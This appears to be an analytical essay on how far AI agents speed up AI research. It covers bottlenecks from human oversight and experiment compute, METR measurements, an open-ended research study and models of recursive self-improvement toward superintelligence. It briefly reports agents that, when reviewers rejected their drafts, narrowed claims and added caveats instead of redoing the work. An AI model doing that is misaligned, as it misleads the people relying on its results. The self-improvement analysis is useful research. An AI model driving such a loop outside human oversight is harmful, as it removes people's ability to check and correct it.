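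Kwa, who works at METR, shows that code output could have increased eightfold without progress doubling. He first estimates how much more a researcher produces overall, assuming that coding used to take half of the researcher's time and that AI speeds up nothing else. If output is a geometric mean of code and other work, it rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

Other elasticities between 0.5 and 2 give nearly the same answer, from 2.75 to 2.91. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would write eight times as much of it only if coding had become extremely fast, which would also leave them far more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they would spend most of their time coding, so a smaller increase in speed would produce the same amount.

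Progress at an AI company also depends on computing power, which faster researchers don't increase. Using an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa raises the gain in researcher output to the power of 0.55, so a 2.83-fold gain in output becomes a 1.77-fold gain in progress. On this estimate, researchers would have to produce about 3.5 times as much to double the company's progress. In the first quarter of 2026, just before the system card appeared, Anthropic's code output per person was 5.8 times its old level. The same calculation gives a 1.6-fold gain in overall progress, consistent with the company's statement.

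Kwa's calculation is hard to reconcile with the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated. With that elasticity, Anthropic's researchers would have to write code about 270 times as fast per hour and spend only 1.5 per cent of their time on it. Kwa already considers 3.5 per cent implausibly low. The two elasticities differ somewhat in what they measure, since Kwa assumes people can move their time between tasks. But the conflict suggests either that Anthropic faces weaker bottlenecks than open-source developers do, or that much of its additional code is worth less than the old code.

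Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In the first METR trial, the changes that developers made with AI contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines as those made without it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. In a version of the model where AI speeds up important code less than routine code, this raises researcher output by a factor of 1.84 to 2.08. Kwa's best guess is a factor of about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

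Experiments are closer to research results than lines of code are. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The increase coincided with greater use of Codex, but the company's computing power also grew significantly. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that this makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents.

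A laboratory with twice as many chips could run twice as many experiments of the same size even if its agents contributed nothing. A ten-minute test and a week-long training run also count equally. Teams that lost access to Astra under the August restrictions may have switched to running more but smaller experiments, in which case the record partly reflects the restrictions. OpenAI doesn't claim that research sped up in proportion, and expects overall progress to lag behind such measures.

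### What else could shrink the gains

All of these results are compatible with bottlenecks, and some fit them closely. In the GitHub data, the gain falls from 150 per cent for pull requests to 50 per cent for projects, and Demirer and colleagues assume that the tools help directly with pull requests but not with the later stages. *Vibe Coding* describes a panel of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams in which individual gains persisted up to May 2026, while review time grew several times faster than those gains. Bottlenecks should produce such delays, but bugs per developer and incidents per pull request also grew several times faster, which suggests that some of the additional code was worse.

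Low-value output could cause much of the shrinkage without any bottleneck. When code takes less effort to write, more of it is worth writing, including code with little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a chart of all the dependencies between tasks in a project, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. Such work may be worth doing, but it is unlikely to raise finished results in proportion. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that, by one engineer's estimate, would have taken a person four years. The fixes made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, which is clearly useful. But they were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time, or it would probably have assigned an engineer to them already.

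Some of the pattern may also come from how output is measured. A developer who fixes twice as many faults in one project opens twice as many pull requests but still works on one project. If she publishes a new version every month, her number of releases also stays the same, even if each contains twice as many improvements. The fall from 2.5 to 1.3 could therefore occur even if no work is lost or delayed. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can judge software quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

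The gain in releases may also be smaller than the gain in code because the study follows developers for 30 weeks after they adopt a tool, and a team may need longer to finish a large project or change how it reviews code. The business software company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its pull requests per developer. The gap between the two gains should close over time if slow adjustment is the main cause, but persist if there is a lasting bottleneck.

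Weak demand probably explains part of the result from the app stores, since people have limited time for new apps. Demand limits an AI company's research less, because the company uses its own results and a better training method is valuable as soon as it works. Anthropic, for example, already has more ideas than it can pursue, and its progress on them depends partly on how many it has the computing power to test.

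## Rival explanations: model ability and the cost of experiments

Anthropic is short of computing power for testing ideas, which suggests that experiments may limit AI research more than inference speed, tools or human time do. Or the models may not be good enough yet, which would explain why people spend so much time directing and checking them.

### Whether oversight time reduces to ability

The argument that human time is really a matter of ability has four steps:

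1. People direct and check agents because agents misunderstand requests, choose poor approaches and make mistakes.
2. A more able model does these things less often.
3. When failures are rarer, people can safely spend less time on each piece of work.
4. So human time is scarce only because ability is limited, and a better model would do more to relieve the shortage than extra staff would.

Much of the time people now spend on agents fits this argument. In the earlier example of a two-hour task, the researcher spent more than half of her delegation time redoing failed work, so a model that never failed would save her more time than quicker reviews could. OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished contains mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

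Agents are also getting better at finishing work alone. OpenAI estimates that their unaided success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

People direct and check work for reasons other than the risk that the worker will do it badly, and the argument overlooks this. In the duplicate-text project, whether a translation counts as a duplicate depends on what the company wants its model to be good at. A very capable agent could explain the consequences of each choice, but someone at the company would still have to choose. Skilled workers also need background knowledge of the project. METR compares the people who set the human times for its tests to new hires or freelance contractors, who, even when highly skilled, take longer than someone who already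 knows the project.

Accountability is another reason for people to spend time on results, since a person who answers for a result needs to know something about it. New claims also need checking, because even a faultless experiment can produce a fluke. But a capable agent could repeat the experiment itself, so the risk of a fluke is a better argument for more experiments than for more human time.

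People also need evidence that a model is reliable before they can stop checking it. Establishing the low error rate in the earlier calculation would take 352 drafts without an error, even for a perfect model. Laboratories replace their models every few months, so people's trust in them may always lag behind the models' ability.

These reasons show that research needs a minimum amount of human time, but not that it has already reached that minimum. In the two-hour example, better models could make the researcher up to three times as fast as she is when working alone before asking and reviewing became the only limits.

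### Changing one thing at a time

A laboratory could compare the explanations by giving some teams a better model, others more reviewers or better tools, and a third group both, while keeping everything else the same. Suppose teams normally finish 10 sound results a month, and that a better model raises this to 15, twice as many reviewers raise it to 12, and both together raise it to 24. Model ability would then be the tighter limit, but doubling the reviewers would add nine results a month with the better model and only two with the old one.

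The comparison also needs a common scale, because a new model and a new reviewer don't cost the same. METR has proposed using total spending on human labour, experiment compute and running the AI, as described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

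METR measured expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about 16 hours on each 1 per cent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models each had up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

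At the human rate, $10,000 would buy about 4 per cent. A larger budget for inference and experiments therefore didn't make up for the agents' shortcomings. However, the human cost is very uncertain, and the agents started from code that contestants had already improved 78 times, so no easy gains were left.

### Time horizons and reliability

The best-known measure of what agents can do is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent should complete with a given probability. METR pays experts to do more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

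chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β (beta) determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would succeed nine times in ten only on tasks of up to about 7 minutes. For a researcher who wants to hand over work without checking it, the relevant horizon is therefore much shorter than the one in most headlines.

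The gap could be partly due to the difficulty of checking, since an agent that succeeds half the time is very useful if somebody can easily pick out the successes. But better checking would probably not solve the whole problem, judging by METR's data on GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50 per cent horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With perfect checking and unlimited retries, it would have completed about two thirds of the tasks, and the others needed a better model or harness.

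Reliability has since improved quickly. The 80 per cent horizon was 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview soon afterwards, though METR had changed its set of tasks since it tested Opus 4.5.

The estimates for the best models are very uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR warns that figures above 16 hours measured with those tasks are unreliable.

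The tasks also differ from research. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI could replace knowledge workers. He quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: software can score every task automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely carry a penalty. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR's *Notes* also report that project maintainers would not have merged about half of the agent-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

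In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80 per cent horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Forecasts based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as high, respectively. Part of the difference comes from whose working time is used to measure task length, since an expert who knows a project may need only a tenth of the time that METR's contractors do. Adjusting for this would still leave a threefold to fourfold gap.

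Naam raises his figure for OpenAI to allow for unclear requests and broken tools, so he doesn't blame the models for all of the failures, but the size of the allowance is his judgement. OpenAI's success rates also vary widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. An agent might fail to launch a run because it makes a mistake or because it lacks access, and a success rate doesn't separate the two.

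### Two research questions that agents couldn't answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research without a fixed score. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have seen the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table have shifted from what a model expects. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

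Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in the OpenClaw harness, with $3,000 for inference, time on rented chips and full web access. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had to fix one bug in OpenClaw, but the agents did the rest of the engineering. Nearly all of the collaborators surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

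The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. But the agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

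AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their inference budget unused.

So a larger inference budget or more automatic criticism would probably not have fixed these papers. Kirgis and colleagues blame the agents' poor judgement about what makes research worth publishing, uncreative responses to problems, failure to abandon dead ends, poor use of time and money, and tendency to forget instructions. Some of the co-authors would describe the causes differently, for example as the agents becoming locked into early beliefs.

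They also tested whether the harness caused the failures. They had Claude Fable 5 rewrite it after some trial runs, with limited success. They then repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all of the same failures. This time the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left almost 100 hours unused, which partly explains why its experiments were too small. The repeat changed both the model and the harness, so it can't separate their effects, but it suggests that a fault specific to OpenClaw is unlikely.

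Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. A good deal of AI progress may come from work with a clear score to improve, where agents have done much better.

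The rule against human guidance is the part of the experiment that matters most for the dispute about bottlenecks. In an ordinary project, a supervisor might have noticed on the first day that an agent had dropped a good idea after a poor test, and told it to try again with better data. If a little advice like this would have saved the papers, a little more human direction could make up for a lot of missing ability. The experiment shows that ability limits what agents can do alone, and repeating it with one hour of expert advice a day would show how much ability limits them when they have help.

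METR has found similar weaknesses in more recent tests with longer, more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

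### Experiment compute

Even a perfect model that needed no supervision would have to test its ideas. Experiment compute is the computing power used for these tests, not for running the agents. If a laboratory's chips can complete twenty training runs a week, agents that propose two hundred ideas won't produce ten times as many results unless they also learn more from each run.

How serious this limit is depends on whether careful thought can replace experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research compute, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and adding labour can keep raising output even with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits output however much labour is added.

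They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper over this period while wages rose, and the estimate comes from how strongly the companies responded:

ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

In this baseline version σ is 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When Whitfill and Wu instead took the useful input to be the number of experiments near the scale of the largest current models, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

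An invented example shows how the same history can support both results.

| | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute, relative to wages | 1 | 0.5 |
| Compute per employee | 1 | 6 |
| Compute that one frontier-scale experiment needs | 1 | 10 |
| Price of one such experiment, relative to wages | 1 | 5 |
| Such experiments per employee | 1 | 0.6 |

The price of raw compute halved, and the company bought six times as much per employee. Such a large response indicates that compute and labour are substitutes, with a σ of about 2.6. The price of an experiment, however, rose fivefold, and the company cut the number per employee by only 40 per cent. This gives a σ of about 0.3, as the company seems unable to do without experiments. Spending on compute tripled relative to wages under both measures.

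Raw compute is the better measure if researchers can keep learning what they need from experiments of a fixed size. But if each experiment needs a set fraction of the compute that goes into the largest model, even a thousandth, then each one takes more compute as models grow, and the number of experiments is the better measure. The baseline uses better data. However, adding the size of the company's training runs changed σ completely, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct.

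The data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

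The baseline estimate of σ is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When they used another method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this difference would matter a great deal to a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. The estimates also describe human researchers, since AI did little of the work before 2025.

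More recent evidence suggests that experiment compute has not severely limited AI-assisted research so far. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. AI assistance could hardly have had such an effect if extra labour were useless without extra experiments.

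That reasoning depends on evidence outsiders can't see. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Researchers at OpenAI still value compute highly. In a company survey, the median respondent would have given up 30 per cent of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. In answer to a separate question, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of the team's staff. If these losses are equally bad, and output is a weighted geometric mean of compute and staff, then 1 per cent more compute is worth about as much as 1.4 per cent more staff. The questions were hypothetical, and a team's compute may include the chips its agents run on.

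### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined each of their colleagues replaced by 30 AI copies, every copy as skilled as the original and 30 times as fast, which would give a company 900 times as much intellectual labour. The copies would have their own chips, while compute for experiments and training would grow only as fast as before.

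| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | AI progress overall | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 10 years' worth in 4 or 5 | 2 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, perhaps far more | 60 years' worth in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 | 5 to 10 |

Most of them named the running time of experiments as the main limit, and one said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Even so, all of them expected a large acceleration. If everything except the slow experiments became 900 times as fast, then by Amdahl's law a twofold overall speed-up would mean experiments currently take half of the time in AI research, and a twentyfold speed-up would mean they take only 5 per cent.

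The researchers disagreed mainly about how much better use a company could make of its chips. Their estimates of the gain ranged from 5 per cent to fivefold for removing every bug, and from 5 per cent to tenfold for running experiments at the smallest useful scale. Small experiments are limited because some methods work only in large models. Training on human feedback, for example, may not improve GPT-2 even though it improves GPT-4.

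According to these answers, the compute needed for experiments depends partly on ability, because a better researcher, human or artificial, needs fewer runs to learn the same thing. But the interviews took place in March 2024, before any of the five had worked with today's agents. Forethought found the five through professional contacts and thinks they represent people who expect fast progress.

### Experiments outside the computer

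In other sciences, computing power may limit progress much less than laboratory tests, clinical trials and approval do. Suppose a drug candidate takes one year to design, two to test in cells and animals, six to test in people and one to get through approval. A company can work on ten candidates at a time, and one in ten becomes a medicine. If we assume for simplicity that failures take as long as successes, the company produces one medicine per decade.

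| Change | Years per candidate | Medicines per decade |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| AI designs candidates instantly | 9 | 1.1 |
| Automation halves cell and animal testing | 9 | 1.1 |
| Human trials take half as long | 7 | 1.4 |
| One candidate in five succeeds | 10 | 2 |

In drug development, designing candidates faster barely helps. Choosing better candidates helps most, and that depends on the model's ability. But even a model that never chose a bad candidate couldn't shorten the trials unless companies changed how they run them, so patients would still wait ten years for a medicine. Ability could therefore be the main limit on how many medicines appear, while trials determine how soon they do.

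The company would also struggle to find out whether its model had improved. It would need final results for roughly 85 candidates to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, by the usual statistical standard. A coding agent can get that many test results in an afternoon.

Institutions add delays that neither better models nor faster experiments remove. Blekhman lists approval for work with people, animals and pathogens, legal agreements for sharing data and materials, and peer review, where revisions can take years. Blekhman argues that a grant decision within four weeks would help a biologist more than an AI that analyses data ten times as fast.

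Automated laboratories had shortened some physical steps by 2026. Capable, the start-up with the 24-hour cycle from drug design to data, combined fast chemical synthesis with testing in cells and mice on one site. It was still hiring engineers to connect its robotic arms and liquid-handling machines, so people were still involved in the process. A one-day test can't replace an experiment in which mice must grow old before they show a disease. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought the best use of abundant AI labour in such fields would be to design laboratories that give faster physical feedback.

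Physical limits can affect the research itself, as they did with Robin, an AI system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. In a few hours, Robin did literature and data work that would usually take a team weeks or months, and proposed a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. A reader's comment on Blekhman's essay points out that Robin had suggested testing with cells taken directly from the retina and fragments of its light-sensitive cells. The laboratory instead used a standard cell line and beads because they were quicker to get. The same reader suggests testing a few of an AI system's low-ranked candidates alongside its top-ranked ones. If the top-ranked candidates succeed no more often, the system's ability to choose is a limit as well as the laboratory's capacity to test.

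## Whether AI can remove its own bottlenecks

Even instant coding would only double the speed of the duplicate-text project if the training runs and checking still took ten hours. If AI also halved the time for runs and checks every year, by designing shorter runs and automating more of the checks, the project would reach four times its original speed after one year and sixteen times after three.

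Forecasts of AI progress therefore depend heavily on whether AI can relieve its own bottlenecks, because a fixed bottleneck caps the pace of research instead of only delaying the acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a condition that researchers could test with the right data. Two of the nine economists explain in a note for METR (2026) that they need to know whether to expect an acceleration in order to forecast what AI systems will be able to do.

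People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from AI that helps its developers to AI that builds its successors on its own. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if staff, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing.

### The loop from better algorithms to better AI

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method halves the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Existing algorithms affect how much researchers can improve efficiency each year, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder. In most industries, past discoveries have made new ones harder.

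AI adds a second path. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. Three elasticities describe the whole system:

- d is the percentage change in yearly improvements when existing algorithms are 1 per cent more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI;
- c is the percentage change in AI capability from the same 1 per cent gain in efficiency;
- r is the percentage change in yearly improvements when AI is 1 per cent more capable.

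Effects along a path multiply, and separate paths add up. Progress accelerates without outside help if

d + c × r > 1

Suppose d is 0.5, c is 2 and r is 0.2. The total is 0.9, so the growth rate falls unless the laboratory keeps adding staff or chips. If better tools raise r to 0.3, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises without those additions. A small improvement in how research uses AI can therefore change long-run growth from slowing to accelerating.

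By this condition, fully automating AI research would not guarantee that progress accelerates. In the model, progress could still slow down if ideas got harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion.

Scarce inputs weaken the loop mainly through r. If agents lack research taste, better agents help less and less once people have no more time to direct them. If a laboratory can't afford to run its best model widely, the model's ability adds little to research. A shortage of experiment compute has the same effect if compute strongly complements research labour, but Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine from their data whether it does. A shortage of data or training compute acts through c, because even good algorithms then produce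 less capable AI.

More capable AI brings in revenue, which can ease several of these shortages by paying for chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening at individual companies, though such loops work more slowly than those that run through software.

### Growth spurts

An acceleration can also start and then stop. In one of the paper's examples, training depends on two algorithms, and AI can improve only one of them. If their compute costs add up, overall efficiency A depends on the two separate efficiencies as follows:

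1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both start at 1, A is 0.5. If AI then makes the second algorithm ten times as efficient, A rises to 0.91, a gain of 82 per cent. Another tenfold improvement raises A by only 9 per cent, and A can never exceed 1. Amdahl's law applies here too, with compute in place of time. During the first improvement, the laboratory's progress might look like the start of runaway acceleration.

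A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches a natural ceiling. If low-level code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as in speeding up inference, and smaller ones in designing new kinds of model. Growth could pick up again if AI later learned to improve the algorithm that was holding back the rest.

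### The 15 per cent threshold

To estimate how strong the loop is today, the paper measures capability in points on Epoch AI's index. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so 1 per cent more research effort has raised efficiency by about 1 per cent. Models gain about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and the paper assumes that a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

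If algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, AI gains 6.5 points. For the next 6.5 points to take no longer, research effort must also grow by a factor of 2.7. The threshold is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent more research productivity for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

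The estimate of the actual gain is much rougher. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Evidence from that time didn't clearly show any gain from AI, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The table shows how much the result depends on it.

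| Gain in research productivity over the 16 points | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.4 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 15% | No stronger |

Naam concludes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. That matches the first row, which uses the lower of the two gains that technical workers reported to METR when asked about the value of their work. Naam may therefore disagree with Cunningham and colleagues more about how much AI helps than about how the loop works.

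Naam's case also rests on agents' limited ability to work without help. OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided on only 86 per cent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. To improve itself without people, an AI system would have to complete long chains of such tasks, and some of these chains take people weeks or months. Naam expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but doubts that it will become a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough.

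### How weak the inputs are

The fourfold estimate describes work with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap to Opus 4.8, a different model. The estimate is also about people's own output, and labour is only one input to research. Averaging over 16 points hides any change in the gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues believe that this gain is rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

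The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate, because published figures for algorithmic progress range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on the scale of the models and which parts of training the figures cover. If the true figure is 10 and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to 7 per cent and the loop is already self-sustaining. If it is 1.5, the threshold is 42 per cent.

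The most serious gap is in the data on research inference. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures on how much AI companies spend on running AI for their own research. The gap matters because the paper has a second way to estimate the gain per point:

gain per point = value of a point in extra inference × inference's share of research spending

Older studies imply that one point is worth as much to a laboratory as 15 to 30 per cent more inference with the same model. If inference takes 10 per cent of research spending, each point adds 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. The loop needs 15 per cent, so it would be five to ten times too weak, which matches Naam's estimate. Even if a point is worth 30 per cent more inference, inference would have to take about half of all research spending to reach that threshold. The formula assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently. Their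 spending records would show how close inference's share is to half.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. But the share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, which would have very different implications for whether AI can remove its own bottlenecks.

### What METR's November report adds

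In an 11-week investigation, METR found that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on the company's internal version of the capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reports an earlier estimate of 1.7, which left out Anthropic's newest unreleased models.

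If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, as METR guesses, it raised the pace of progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is more than many had predicted, including Ryan Greenblatt, who according to thezvi had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The estimate also weakens one of Naam's arguments from September, that there was no sign yet of an acceleration.

A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic's inputs were growing throughout, and a single large gain from automating most coding could produce the same figures before the pace levels off. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research.

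Anthropic's staff gave a far higher estimate of their own productivity, about 12 times what it would be without AI. That exceeds the roughly tenfold gain in the last row of the table, but the staff were using newer models with higher scores, so the gain per point would be smaller than the table suggests. The answers came from informal polls on Slack, and METR considers them very weak evidence.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed by ETV Bharat that the company redacted details of what drives the speed-up because they are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Anthropic has removed its bottlenecks or just hasn't reached them yet.

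### Why the limits may give way

AI already works on most of the limits that slow AI research. Agents write tools for themselves, as Astra did for its maze game, and they review code before it merges. They also make programs run faster, which saves compute. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The results depend on how inefficient the original code was, so real training runs would gain much less, but Claude models are improving rapidly at this task.

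Faster inference could create its own feedback loop. If AI finds a way to run models at half the cost, a laboratory can run twice as many agents on the same chips, and some of those agents can look for further savings. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, this loop adds to the main one, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. The inference loop looks weak at present, since when METR let agents spend more on speeding up a small training program, their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars.

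A shortage of compute might also change what researchers look for. Many past improvements worked best in very large training runs, which suggests that progress would stall without more compute. But researchers may have found these methods because laboratories kept building larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at small scale, as university groups already do.

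In a broader argument quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the writer Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research to mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple addition to solving famous open problems in about three years. In both fields, he argues, persistence and ideas from neighbouring areas help a lot, and models can practise on problems whose answers are easy to check. He estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work each week as a person.

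Anthropic suggests that organisations may also get better at finding and fixing bottlenecks with practice, and that this could become their most important skill.

### How much difference relief would make

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other. In AI research, an improvement starts to amplify itself if it leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. The reproduction number is

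potential gain × share of the gain that survives ÷ rate at which research gets harder

Burtsev uses "operational closure" to mean the share of the potential gain from an improvement in AI that is actually achieved, where the potential gain is how much the improvement would raise research productivity if there were no bottlenecks. Human review, a lack of compute for experiments and security restrictions can all reduce this share. People can stay involved without lowering it much if they evaluate AI's contributions efficiently.

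In the paper's second scenario, the potential gain starts at 3, half of it survives, and research gets harder at a rate of 2. The reproduction number is 3 × 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75, so improvements fade. If better tools and quicker review let 80 per cent of the gain survive, the reproduction number rises to 1.2 and improvements amplify, even though the AI itself has not improved.

In this model, adding staff or chips speeds up progress without necessarily changing the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may be hard to notice. The time needed to turn an improvement into a new model also limits the speed of progress. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month delay, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, however many researchers there are.

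Burtsev simulates four strengths of feedback and compares them with no feedback. AGI here means broad competence across important tasks, and superintelligence means much higher performance on the same tasks.

| Potential gain | Reproduction number at the start | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 53 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 0.45 |

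Even weak feedback saves many years. In every case the reproduction number eventually falls below 1, because research gets harder near the limit of what current methods can achieve. A scientific breakthrough could move that limit and start another period of amplification.

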